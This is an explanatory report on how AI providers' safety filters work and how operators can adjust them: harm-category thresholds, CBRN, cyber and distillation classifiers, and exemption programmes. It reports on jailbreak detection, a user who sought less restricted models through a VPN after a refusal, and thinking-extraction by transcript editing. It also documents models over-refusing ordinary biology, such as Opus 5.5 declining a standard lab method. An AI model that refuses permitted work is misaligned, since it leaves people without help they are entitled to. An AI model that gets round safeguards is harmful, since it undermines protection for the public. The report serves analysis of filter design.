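Microsoft also offers detectors without severity levels. In December 2025 the detectors for jailbreak attempts, known text and public code were on by default, and any customer could turn them off. However, operators must keep some of them on in certain situations to be covered by Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims.

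Three more detectors were off by default. They look for malicious instructions hidden in documents, answers that the source documents don't support, and personal information in the completion. The first two work only if the operator's software marks which parts of the prompt are documents.

Operators can also apply blocklists of their own terms, or Microsoft's ready-made profanity list, to prompts, completions or both. A publisher in a libel dispute might use one to keep a real person's name out of generated text. A blocklist can't exempt a harmless phrase that another filter blocks.

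Each Microsoft scan adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. If the delays add up, scanning an agent's input, tool call, tool response and output would add roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds.

The medium default doesn't apply to every model on the platform. In June 2026, Microsoft used it for the OpenAI image generators it hosts, but set a low threshold, which is stricter, for image models that customers deploy from its catalogue through a serverless API. Some types of model deployed this way had no content filtering.

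### Google's Gemini models

The filter categories that operators can adjust for Gemini vary slightly among the direct Gemini API, Google Cloud and Firebase. Firebase is Google's toolkit for app developers and works with either of the other two. In October 2026 Google listed harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks for the direct API. The Google Cloud documentation listed the first four in June 2026. The Firebase guide of October 2026 listed those four plus, for some models and regions, civic integrity, meaning content that could mislead voters.

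None of these categories covers violence as such. "Dangerous content" covers text that promotes, facilitates or enables dangerous activities, and "harassment" covers threats and abuse. A murder scene in a novel fits neither category well, although a classifier could still give it a high score. Google suggests that a developer writing video game dialogue might accept more content in the "dangerous" category.

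Google names its thresholds after what they block:

- BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE blocks content that scores low, medium or high, and allows only "negligible".
- BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE blocks content that scores medium or high.
- BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH blocks content that scores high.
- BLOCK_NONE blocks nothing in that category but still returns the scores.
- OFF blocks nothing in that category and returns no scores.

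BLOCK_NONE isn't available through every means of accessing Google's models. In June 2026 Google restricted it on Google Cloud, where some users of generally available models couldn't select it. The October list of settings for the direct API includes "off" but not "block_none", although the Firebase guide from the same week includes both. An operator that wants scores without blocking, perhaps to run its own moderation, should check that the setting works for its account and model before relying on it.

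#### Defaults by model generation

In October 2026, the default on the direct API was Off for Gemini 2.5 and every later model. Google says this is because the models are safe enough on their own for most uses. In June 2026, the default on Google Cloud was also Off, starting with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google Cloud's documentation page still listed BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE as the default in its instructions for raw web requests. That is probably left over from an earlier generation of models, because the page's main list and its description of the Cloud console both give Off.

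An operator that relied on an older model's default blocking could have lost that filter by moving to Gemini 2.5, even without changing any settings. Setting each category explicitly avoids this problem. Google offers one setting per category for both prompts and answers, whereas Microsoft lets operators set them separately.

#### Probability, severity or both

Google Cloud lets the operator choose between two blocking methods. SEVERITY, the default, blocks content when either its probability score or its severity score reaches the threshold. PROBABILITY uses only the probability score, as the direct Gemini API does.

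The difference matters for content that has a low probability of being harmful but a high severity if it is. Google's Firebase guide gives the example of medical and historical discussions that mention violence. At BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, the direct API would allow such a discussion because its probability is low, while Google Cloud's default method would block it because its severity is high. Using severity helps catch serious requests that are disguised as harmless ones, but it also blocks more harmless writing about serious subjects, including crime fiction.

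Under SEVERITY, either the probability score or the severity score can trigger a block, so switching from PROBABILITY at the same threshold can add blocks but never remove them. The switch would not help an operator whose users trade friendly insults, which Google describes as high in probability and low in severity.

The Cloud console, where many developers try out settings, can filter only by probability, not severity. An operator that chooses a threshold there and then uses the API's default method may therefore see blocks that did not appear in testing.

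The two scores may also have different cut-offs between levels. In Google's sample responses, a probability score of 0.23 counts as negligible, while a severity score of 0.28 counts as low and one of 0.31 as medium. An operator writing its own rules for the raw scores shouldn't assume that 0.3 means the same on both scales.

### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from several companies on Bedrock. The adjustable filters belong to a guardrail that the operator creates. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (May 2026 version) explains that the operator applies a guardrail by giving its ID and version in the call to the model. If the call doesn't specify a guardrail and the operator's organisation doesn't enforce one, none of these filters runs.

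In January 2026, operators couldn't use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails with image-generation models, embedding models (which turn text into numbers for searching) or reranking models (which reorder search results), according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

The developer who writes the API call doesn't always choose the filter settings. Since April 2026, a company's central security team has been able to enforce guardrails on every AWS account in its organisation (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). A developer at a large publisher could therefore be subject to a filter that nobody on the product team set up.

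#### Categories and strengths

AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* listed five harm categories in January 2026: hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. A sixth filter covers prompt attacks, such as attempts to override the model's instructions. AWS defines violence as glorifying or threatening physical harm, so a murder scene that doesn't glorify the killing arguably falls outside the category. Misconduct covers seeking or providing information about criminal activity, so a novelist who asks how a killer might get rid of a body is more likely to trigger the misconduct filter.

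Each filter has a strength, which the operator sets separately for prompts and responses. The strength determines how confident the classifier must be before the guardrail acts, as AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* set out in August 2026:

- High blocks content that the classifier flags with low, medium or high confidence.
- Medium blocks content flagged with medium or high confidence.
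- Low blocks only content flagged with high confidence.
- None blocks nothing.

"Low" is the loosest active setting on Bedrock but the strictest on Microsoft's Foundry, so an operator that copies its settings by name from one host to the other would reverse them. Bedrock's scale measures only how likely the content is to be harmful, so a serious but vaguely worded threat may get past every setting except High.

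AWS lets operators choose whether a guardrail blocks harmful content or only reports it. Its documentation describes no approval process for the report-only option, whereas Microsoft limits its equivalent to approved customers. The AWS documentation cited here is for its European Sovereign Cloud, and AWS warns that features can vary by region.

In applications that retrieve documents, the operator can tag the user's own words so that the guardrail checks only those words on input and ignores system instructions, search results and earlier conversation. With this setting, the forensic engineering firm's accident reports would no longer trigger the input filter, though the output filter could still stop an answer that repeated them. In May 2026, tagging worked through AWS's software development kit but not through its console.

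Operators also choose between two versions of the filters. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, from April 2026, describes the Standard tier as more robust than the Classic tier, with support for more languages and for code. However, Standard requires cross-region inference, so AWS may run the check in a different region. An operator that must keep data in one place would have to confirm which regions AWS may use.

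#### What AWS screens regardless

A call without a guardrail still goes through AWS's own abuse detection. In November 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described automated checks of images in requests and answers for apparent child sexual abuse material. AWS may block a request that contains such an image, review the image and report it to the authorities.

For some models, AWS also keeps text for later analysis. With most OpenAI models on Bedrock, it stores classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review the flagged part. Some customers can obtain exemptions, which for the two Claude models last until the end of 2026. AWS doesn't share the stored text with the models' developers.

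This analysis takes place offline, so it doesn't stop individual answers. But AWS may email the account holder about suspected violations and suspend access if nobody replies. The rules have changed recently; in April 2026 AWS was still telling customers that Bedrock didn't store inputs or outputs.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's free Moderation API is a separate endpoint (an address that the operator's software calls in addition to the model) rather than an adjustable filter. The software sends text and gets back an assessment of whether that text falls into various harm categories. The operator then decides what to do. If its software ignores the result, the request to the model goes ahead as usual.

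An operator can't leave out a filter in the request path, because it is part of the same call that produces the answer. OpenAI's checks on GPT-5 and Astra work this way, and its guidance on them describes no threshold that an ordinary operator can set. Text that passes the Moderation API can still fail these checks, because they look for misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. With Bedrock, an operator can attach a guardrail to a model call or use it separately, by sending text to it through AWS's ApplyGuardrail API without calling a model.

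Anthropic's October 2026 guidance describes how operators can recognise a block and re-run the request on another model. It doesn't offer a choice of harm categories or thresholds. Operators can still influence the result by changing the system prompt or choosing another Claude model, but they have no setting comparable to Microsoft's or Google's.

Operators who buy the same models through a cloud host can get adjustable filters. Microsoft's guardrails apply to the OpenAI models it sells, and a Bedrock guardrail can cover the text and chat models hosted there. Those settings change only the host's filters, not the model developer's. A host may also add a fixed check. Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, from May 2026, describes a classifier that checks images sent to Claude on Google Cloud for child sexual abuse material. This classifier is separate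 from the filters that come with Anthropic's models.

### The settings compared

| Platform and date of documentation | Adjustable harm categories | Settings, strictest first | Acts on | Default | Restricted settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, December 2025 to June 2026 | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Low, Medium, High, then annotate only or off | Severity | Medium for text | Annotate only and off |
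| Gemini API, October 2026 | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous, jailbreak | Low and above, medium and above, only high, off | Probability | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | None listed |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, June 2026 | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous | Low and above, medium and above, only high, then BLOCK_NONE or OFF | Either probability or severity | OFF from Gemini 2.5 Flash | BLOCK_NONE |
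| Amazon Bedrock, January to August 2026 | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attack | High, Medium, Low, None | Confidence, a form of probability | No guardrail | None listed |
| OpenAI's own API, undated guidance | None described | Separate Moderation API only | Not applicable | Fixed checks | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's own API, October 2026 | None described | None described | Not applicable | Fixed checks | Not applicable |

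### One passage on four platforms

A novelist pastes this into the writing assistant and asks for the next page:

"Marek held the informer's head under the canal until the kicking stopped. Then he lit a cigarette."

This example assumes that Microsoft's classifier grades the passage as medium for violence, Google's gives it a low probability of being dangerous content but a high severity, and Amazon's flags it for violence with medium confidence. Microsoft's published definitions would support a grade of either low or medium, since they count a violent scene in fiction without glorification as low and a graphic depiction of death at medium intensity as medium.

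| Platform | Assumed score | Default setting | Loosest active filter | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Medium severity | Blocked at Medium | Passes at High | Passes, with approval |
| Gemini API | Low probability, high severity | Passes, filter off | Passes at BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | Passes |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Low probability, high severity | Passes, filter off | Blocked at BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | Passes |
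| Amazon Bedrock | Medium confidence | Passes, no guardrail | Passes at Low | Passes |

Foundry blocks the passage at the default threshold but allows it once the operator raises the threshold to High, which needs no approval. At BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, one Google route blocks the passage and the other allows it, despite identical scores, because only Google Cloud takes severity into account. All four platforms would block the passage at their strictest setting.

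Google and Amazon run no adjustable filter by default, so their default results don't depend on the assumed scores. Microsoft's default result does, because its filter would have let the novelist's scene through if the classifier had graded it as low.

Microsoft's classifier also checks the model's continuation of a user's passage. If the model writes a gorier scene and the classifier grades it as high severity, even the loosest threshold available without approval would block it. A company testing settings for this product should therefore include the model's continuations as well as the passages users paste in.

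### Why "block none" does not mean unfiltered

BLOCK_NONE turns off automated blocking in one category. The classifier still scores the text, and the other categories keep their own settings. If an operator applies BLOCK_NONE to dangerous content but leaves a strict threshold on harassment, the filter may still block a scene in which one character threatens another.

Google's fixed filters also stay on, even when every adjustable category is set to BLOCK_NONE or OFF. One blocks child sexual abuse material, and another blocks answers that may expose sensitive personal data such as bank account numbers or national identity numbers. A scene in a novel where a detective reads out a suspect's account number could conceivably trigger the second filter.

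Gemini itself can also refuse to write the drowning scene, and turning the filters off doesn't make a refusal less likely. Google reminds operators that its Prohibited Use Policy still applies to apps with looser settings.

On Microsoft's platform and Amazon Bedrock, turning off the configurable filters also doesn't remove every provider check. Microsoft's abuse monitoring, which looks for misuse of the service, is separate from its guardrails, so an operator with permission to turn the filters off needs another approval to change the monitoring. Microsoft may also apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. On Bedrock, an operator that removes its own guardrail can still get the block message quoted in the title of AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*.

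That June 2026 post attributes blocks and refusals to the model's training, the model provider's usage policy and AWS's platform protections. It acknowledges that these safeguards can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate business need, and gives the example of police analysts who review threatening messages. AWS advises affected customers to check that the provider's policy permits their use case, then compare several models on their own data.

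## What do the filters against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons block?

CBRN filters block requests for help making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On some models they also block large parts of ordinary biology, because much of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can help people make vaccines as well as weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI do not let customers adjust these filters, but they exempt some customers they have vetted.

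### Why the operator doesn't get to choose

When a publisher loosens a violence filter, most of the consequences fall on the publisher and its readers. A biological weapon would harm people who have never heard of the product. An operator can accept risks to its own business, but it can't accept this one on behalf of strangers.

A setting open to everyone would also defeat the filter, because an attacker could become an operator by opening an API account and then switch the filter off. Vetted exemptions carry some of this risk too. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) considers attackers who pass the vetting themselves or steal an exempt customer's API key, the code that identifies an account. Anthropic monitors exempt customers' usage and watches for leaked keys.

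Anthropic concedes in the same report that no solid real-world statistics exist on the risk of AI helping someone build a CBRN weapon. In Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said the specific worry was that AI could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. He said Anthropic wanted to lean towards caution if it couldn't rule that out. The argument for fixed filters therefore rests on how much harm an attack could do rather than on a measured probability, and how much lawful work the filters can justifiably block is a matter of judgement.

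### A narrow filter in May 2025

Kaplan was explaining AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that Anthropic first applied in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's rules for increasingly capable models, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, require these protections if a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons, or if the company can't rule this out. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was that capable, but applied the protections as a precaution.

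ASL-3 includes measures that protect the model from theft and deployment measures that limit what customers can get from it. The deployment measures combine classifiers that block content in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and manual vetting of customers who need an exemption.

Anthropic aimed these measures narrowly at extended help that would take a weapons project beyond what people could already manage without a language model. It expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Claude adds little by repeating individual facts that are commonly available, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent, so Anthropic did not try to withhold them, although the filter might sometimes block them by accident.

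The filter caught more than this description suggests. Before release, Anthropic tested it on several sets of biology questions. It blocked either the question or the model's answer for 100% of questions from an internal trial about planning an attack, 64.6% of WMDP, a question set used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark for expert virology. Anthropic did not expect to reach 100% on the last two, because their creators had left out the most dangerous material. It treated the results as evidence of coverage, but a virologist might see the 72.3% as evidence that the filter also blocks legitimate questions.

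Retraining the filter to stop newly found jailbreaks could also make it block more harmless questions. Anthropic generated variations on reported attacks and retrained the classifier on them. In one test, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of very difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably undo the increase.

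Some false positives were unrelated to biology. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, an undated help page on a later model with ASL-3 protections, advised developers to avoid encoded text, the long strings that identify versions of source code, and system prompts with complex conditional logic. All of these can resemble attempts to disguise a request, so a programming tool could trigger a weapons filter even when its users ask nothing about weapons.

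In its safeguards report, Anthropic pointed out an advantage of the narrow design. The filter covered few applications, so few people had much incentive to look for a way around it.

### Almost all biology in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is generally available and has classifiers that cover biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and other areas. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. A cybersecurity partner, for example, gets it without the cyber filters. When Fable 5 doesn't answer a biology question, it may well be because the underlying model is good at biology.

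At launch, almost any biology question triggered Fable 5's classifiers, and Anthropic's system passed those questions to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes this as a deliberate trade-off. Refining the classifier before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many customers who never ask about biology.

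In 2025, Anthropic worried mainly about novices. By June 2026, it was also concerned about well-resourced groups doing risky research, and its models had become more useful to them. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A novice's questions may reveal their purpose, but a specialist can ask for help with one technical step in the language of ordinary research and never mention a weapon. The 2025 safeguards report considered an attacker who learns enough from seemingly benign questions, but judged this unlikely because the classifiers were designed to catch it.

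In September 2026 Anthropic published cases of this kind. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five, from late 2025 to mid-2026. One user, affiliated with a military research institute, wanted a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. Other cases involved bird flu, the virus family that includes smallpox, and toxins from venom.

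These cases show that the concern isn't purely hypothetical and that intent is hard to judge. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) quotes the company's cautious statement that the scientists used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to Leong, Anthropic withheld their names because exposure might jeopardise legitimate research. So even after an investigation, the company apparently wasn't certain what all of them intended, and a classifier that reads a single conversation has much less evidence.

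### The August rewrite and the safety margin

To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests across its products, Fable 5 then handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

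The change mostly helps with everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework, and with some clinical work. Dual-use requests, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still go to a weaker model, which by August was Opus 5. Anthropic accepts that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The 85% figure is based on the number of fallbacks, which could drop because the classifier flags fewer harmless requests or because it misses more harmful ones. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no rate.

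In its explanation of the filter, Anthropic sorts biology content into four kinds: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign and clearly benign. The filter intentionally blocks clearly harmful and dual-use content. As a precaution, it also blocks some very likely benign content, and Anthropic calls this blocked portion the safety margin.

Suppose that dual-use requests normally score above 0.60, but a user might disguise one so that it scores 0.50. Setting the threshold at 0.40 leaves a margin that catches the disguised request, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.40 and 0.60. A question about how hospitals identify bacteria in a blood sample might score 0.45, for example. If retraining teaches the classifier to score that question at 0.20, it could go through without a change to the threshold. Anthropic's August update removed only part of the margin, so Anthropic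 still expects to block some requests that carry very little risk.

Text that the user never typed can also trigger a block. Anthropic says in an undated help page that the checks on its Fable models cover files, web search results, memory and content from connected services. If a hospital's assistant opens a virology paper while answering a question about visiting hours during an outbreak, the paper could trigger the fallback.

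Anthropic has since extended the broad filter to Claude Opus 5.5. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), published on 22 September, it has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, so a model can get the broad filter without reaching the more serious capability level. A Russian news report, *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM* (2026), lists the same three fields as blocked and names Opus 5 as the fallback. An operator that upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 therefore gets a more capable model and a broader biology filter.

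| Date | Model | What the filter is meant to block | What it is meant to let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Extended help with CBRN weapons | General science, single common facts |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 at launch | Almost all biology, most chemistry | Other subjects outside the filters |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 after the update | Harmful and dual-use biology, plus a smaller safety margin | Everyday health, education, some clinical work |
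| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | As for Fable 5 and 5.1 | As for Fable 5 and 5.1 |

### How OpenAI screens biology

OpenAI also screens biology requests, and its response depends partly on how often they recur. Under the GPT-5 checks, an organisation that ignores OpenAI's warning can lose access to the model, usually after seven days.

Suppose a company sells a writing tool to 300 laboratories, and one user keeps asking about subjects that OpenAI rates as high-risk. The company's software receives an error, and the company gets a warning by email. If nobody acts on the warning and the requests continue for more than a week, all 300 laboratories could lose the tool. Counting repeated requests makes sense against an attacker who needs weeks of guidance, but a virology laboratory also asks many related questions over many weeks.

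The company can limit the damage by sending identifiers that let OpenAI block a single user. OpenAI currently cannot unblock an identifier, so mistakes are hard to correct, and it expects the company to keep a blocked user from opening a new account. It lists suspicious biological or chemical activity as a current reason for blocking identifiers and warns that the criteria may change. Identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so a company that already sends them with text requests must also send them with image or voice requests.

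OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. It offers a less restricted service to selected institutions, but some blocking remains.

Google's October 2026 settings guide for Gemini lists dangerous weapons among the built-in protections that no customer can change. An operator can't tell from that entry whether a question about vaccine production would trigger the filter, so a company building a biology product on Gemini would have to test its own users' questions.

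### The reply from biologists and clinicians

These filters interrupt ordinary work for many biologists. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan reports that OpenAI's system blocked the answer to a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes during a viral infection. Another researcher was relying on Codex to work through the night before a deadline, but it stopped partway. Someone else couldn't get a finished manuscript spell-checked.

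These people chose to complain, and most were using OpenAI's own products rather than the API, so the thread can't show how common such blocks are. It does show that exemptions don't reach everyone, since several posters with paid personal accounts say they can't apply for trusted access, which OpenAI reserves for institutions. One asks whether there is any way to bypass the messages. Anthropic had expected its narrow filter to give few people a reason to look for a bypass, but a broad filter gives many lawful users a reason to look for one.

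bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test with a clinical question. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked about a laboratory method used in clinical metagenomics, which identifies microbes in a patient's sample by sequencing the DNA in it. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's filter. Quick graded the best two open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%.

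One question, graded by the person who wrote it, is weak evidence for ranking models. But blocking that question protected nobody, because an attacker could have asked any of the other five models. Anthropic could reply that it can't compare every request with what open models already offer, and that it mainly wants to withhold help that weaker models can't give. That argument would justify a filter on the hardest virology, but it is less convincing for a standard laboratory method.

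An anonymous biologist made a broader argument in June 2026, in cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. All technology is dual-use, the biologist argues, so anyone who wants strong regulation has to show with data, not just an imagined catastrophe, that this technology has an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit. The biologist also believes that Anthropic overestimates what intelligence can do in biology, where progress depends on slow experiments that reasoning can't replace. The biologist expects regulation to delay access to these capabilities by less than a year, because Chinese models are close behind.

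The point about experiments applies to weapons as well as medicines, since an attacker who can't do the laboratory work gains less from good advice. But that point is in some tension with the complaint that filters hold research back, because advice good enough to speed up drug discovery would probably help a weapons project too.

An overly strict filter is easier to correct than an epidemic that a lax one failed to prevent. Anthropic, for example, imposed a very broad filter in June and narrowed it in August. This difference is a good reason to be strict when a model is new and poorly understood, but a weaker reason to stay strict for years. Delay in loosening the filter also harms patients waiting for a treatment, who have no more say over it than the possible victims of an attack. Anthropic reported at launch that Mythos 5 had made parts of its own drug-design work about ten times faster.

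SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) proposes restricting a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, opening potentially risky research to verified scientists, and leaving harmless biology open to everyone, including questions close to the boundary. This division might satisfy some of the critics. By that standard, the requests in Anthropic's safety margin should go through. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that Anthropic consulted on its 2025 threat models, tests AI models with 542 expert-written prompts in three tiers. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts in October 2026, and about 57% in early November.

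### The nuclear classifier

Governments keep much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons secret, so a private company can't easily work out what a nuclear filter should look for. Anthropic developed a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier on 21 August.

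NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish possible weapons work from nuclear energy, medicine and policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, and they turned it into a classifier.

The NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic generated more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

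The classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. All the errors were missed weapons prompts, so dividing the 3.8% overall error rate by the 5.2% miss rate gives the share of weapons-related prompts in Anthropic's test, about 73%. In a set of 300, that leaves about 80 benign prompts. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of nearly 4% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them. The true rate could therefore be high enough to matter in live use, where most conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless.

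Anthropic found false positives when it ran the classifier on a share of live Claude traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East and nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current events. It also caught test attacks by Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. Catching these attacks is better evidence than catching the artificial prompts, because nobody had written the attacks to suit the classifier.

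Anthropic corrected the mistakes about current events by adding a step that summarises several flagged conversations together, which provides more context. The company describes the nuclear classifier as a monitoring tool, so there is time for this step. A filter that must decide before the user sees an answer has much less context to use.

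## Which other filters are fixed, and how can a customer get an exception?

Providers also run fixed filters against child sexual abuse material, the exposure of personal data, cyberattacks, and attempts to copy or compete with their models. Customers can apply for exceptions to the cybersecurity and biology filters, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes leave the other filters in place.

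| Filter | Run by | What it covers | Who it mainly protects | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Google, among others | Prompts and answers | Children | None described |
| Sensitive personal data | Google | Answers | People whose data appears | None described |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Anthropic, OpenAI | Exploits, malware, intrusion | Owners of computer systems | For verified customers |
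| Distillation | Anthropic | Copying a model by training on its answers | The provider, and arguably the public | None described |
| Competing models | Anthropic | Help with building frontier AI | The provider | None described |

### Child safety and personal data

In June 2026, Google's fixed filter for prohibited content, usually child sexual abuse material, checked both prompts and answers on Google Cloud. Google listed sensitive personal data only as a reason for stopping an answer. A bank's support assistant could therefore accept a message containing a customer's account number, but Google might cut off the answer if the model repeated the number.

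The lack of an exception matters more for personal data than for sexual material about children, because almost no business has a lawful reason to generate such material, while a bank can lawfully show a customer her own account number. The bank's developers could work around the filter by replacing the number with a placeholder before sending the text to the model, then restoring it in the answer.

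### Offensive cybersecurity

Anthropic divides the cyber requests it blocks into two groups, according to Cycode, a software security company in Anthropic's programme for verified customers. The first group has little or no defensive purpose, and includes writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk. Anthropic doesn't lift these blocks for anyone. The second group is dual-use work, such as exploiting a software vulnerability to show that an attacker could get in. Anthropic blocks this by default but can allow it for verified customers.

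Anthropic changed its limits on cybersecurity work in September 2026. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says that customers can use the company's new general model to find vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. The safeguards still redirect several kinds of work to an Opus model, including exploit generation, scanning compiled programs for flaws, and penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission).

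The announcement credits the new safeguards with 60% fewer false positives and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. These measures differ because interventions also fall when a provider permits something it used to block, as Anthropic did with vulnerability discovery. Customers probably do meet fewer interruptions, but the drop in interventions doesn't show how much better the classifier has become at telling defenders from attackers.

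OpenAI relies more on the pattern of requests. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* described extra automated safeguards for API models that it rates "High" or "Critical" for cyber risk. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to those models. As with its biology checks, OpenAI can restrict one identified end user instead of the whole account, but in cybersecurity cases it does so only after a human review and warnings. A customer who thinks the decision is wrong and can't wait out the seven-day restriction has to contact support.

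### Copying and competing with the provider's model

Distillation means training one model on another's answers to give the new model some of the older one's abilities. Anthropic says people do this on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 launched, it handed certain distillation requests to a less capable model.

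A classifier may struggle to detect people copying a model, because they want good answers on every subject and many of their requests will look ordinary. Anthropic therefore also blocks particular techniques, including one that extracts Claude's "thinking", the reasoning it produces before answering. People did this by editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the transcript of the thinking. API accounts opened since the release of Fable 5.1 can't make such edits. Anthropic will extend this restriction to all customers with future models, and expects it to affect a small number of custom integrations.

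The competing-model filter concerns what the customer is building. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, includes building cutting-edge AI among the subjects that Fable 5's classifiers flag. At launch, Fable 5 gave degraded answers to requests for help with such work instead of declining them. By October, Anthropic listed these requests as a separate block category.

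### Should one layer protect both the public and the provider?

Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety risk because whoever extracts a model's abilities can release them without adequate safeguards. A copy of Fable 5 would lack the original's biology classifiers, and nobody could add them to a copy that strangers had already downloaded. However, those classifiers also block the most dangerous answers from reaching the copier, so the copy would learn mainly from permitted subjects. It might still acquire general reasoning and coding skills that carry over to dangerous work. The distillation filter plausibly protects the public as well as Anthropic's revenue.

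The competing-model filter is harder to defend on safety grounds than the weapons filters. The case for fixing those is that an operator can't accept a catastrophic risk on behalf of strangers. A company that trains a rival chatbot doesn't impose that kind of risk just by competing, and strangers may benefit from lower prices. Anthropic's documentation links the filter to its commercial terms. If the reason were instead that advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it, the restriction would have to bind Anthropic's own researchers too.

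Running both kinds of filter in one layer is convenient for the provider because the classifiers already read the traffic, so adding a category probably takes little extra work. But it reduces customers' trust. An engineer whose training code triggers a safety filter has reason to wonder what the other filters are for, and providers especially need customers to accept the weapons filters. Anthropic's separate category at least lets an operator count these blocks separately. A separate appeals process would be a reasonable next step, because a mistaken exemption from this filter would mainly cost the provider some business.

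### Who can get an exception

The table gives the rules in late 2026, except for the Life Sciences Verification Program, where the information dates from September.

| Programme | Who can apply | What the provider checks | What it loosens | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cyber, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Identity or business registration, description of the work, account security | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Destructive uses and all other filters |
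| Anthropic cyber, Red Team Access | Organisations | The above, plus proof of a professional testing team | Penetration testing, exploit development | As above |
| Anthropic cyber, Specialized Access | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | Testing of systems such as power grids | As above |
| Anthropic life sciences | Invited participants | Criteria not given at launch | Professional research on Mythos 5.1 | All other safeguards |
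| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Identity, trustworthiness, intended use | Defensive work on some models | Other safeguards and usage policies |
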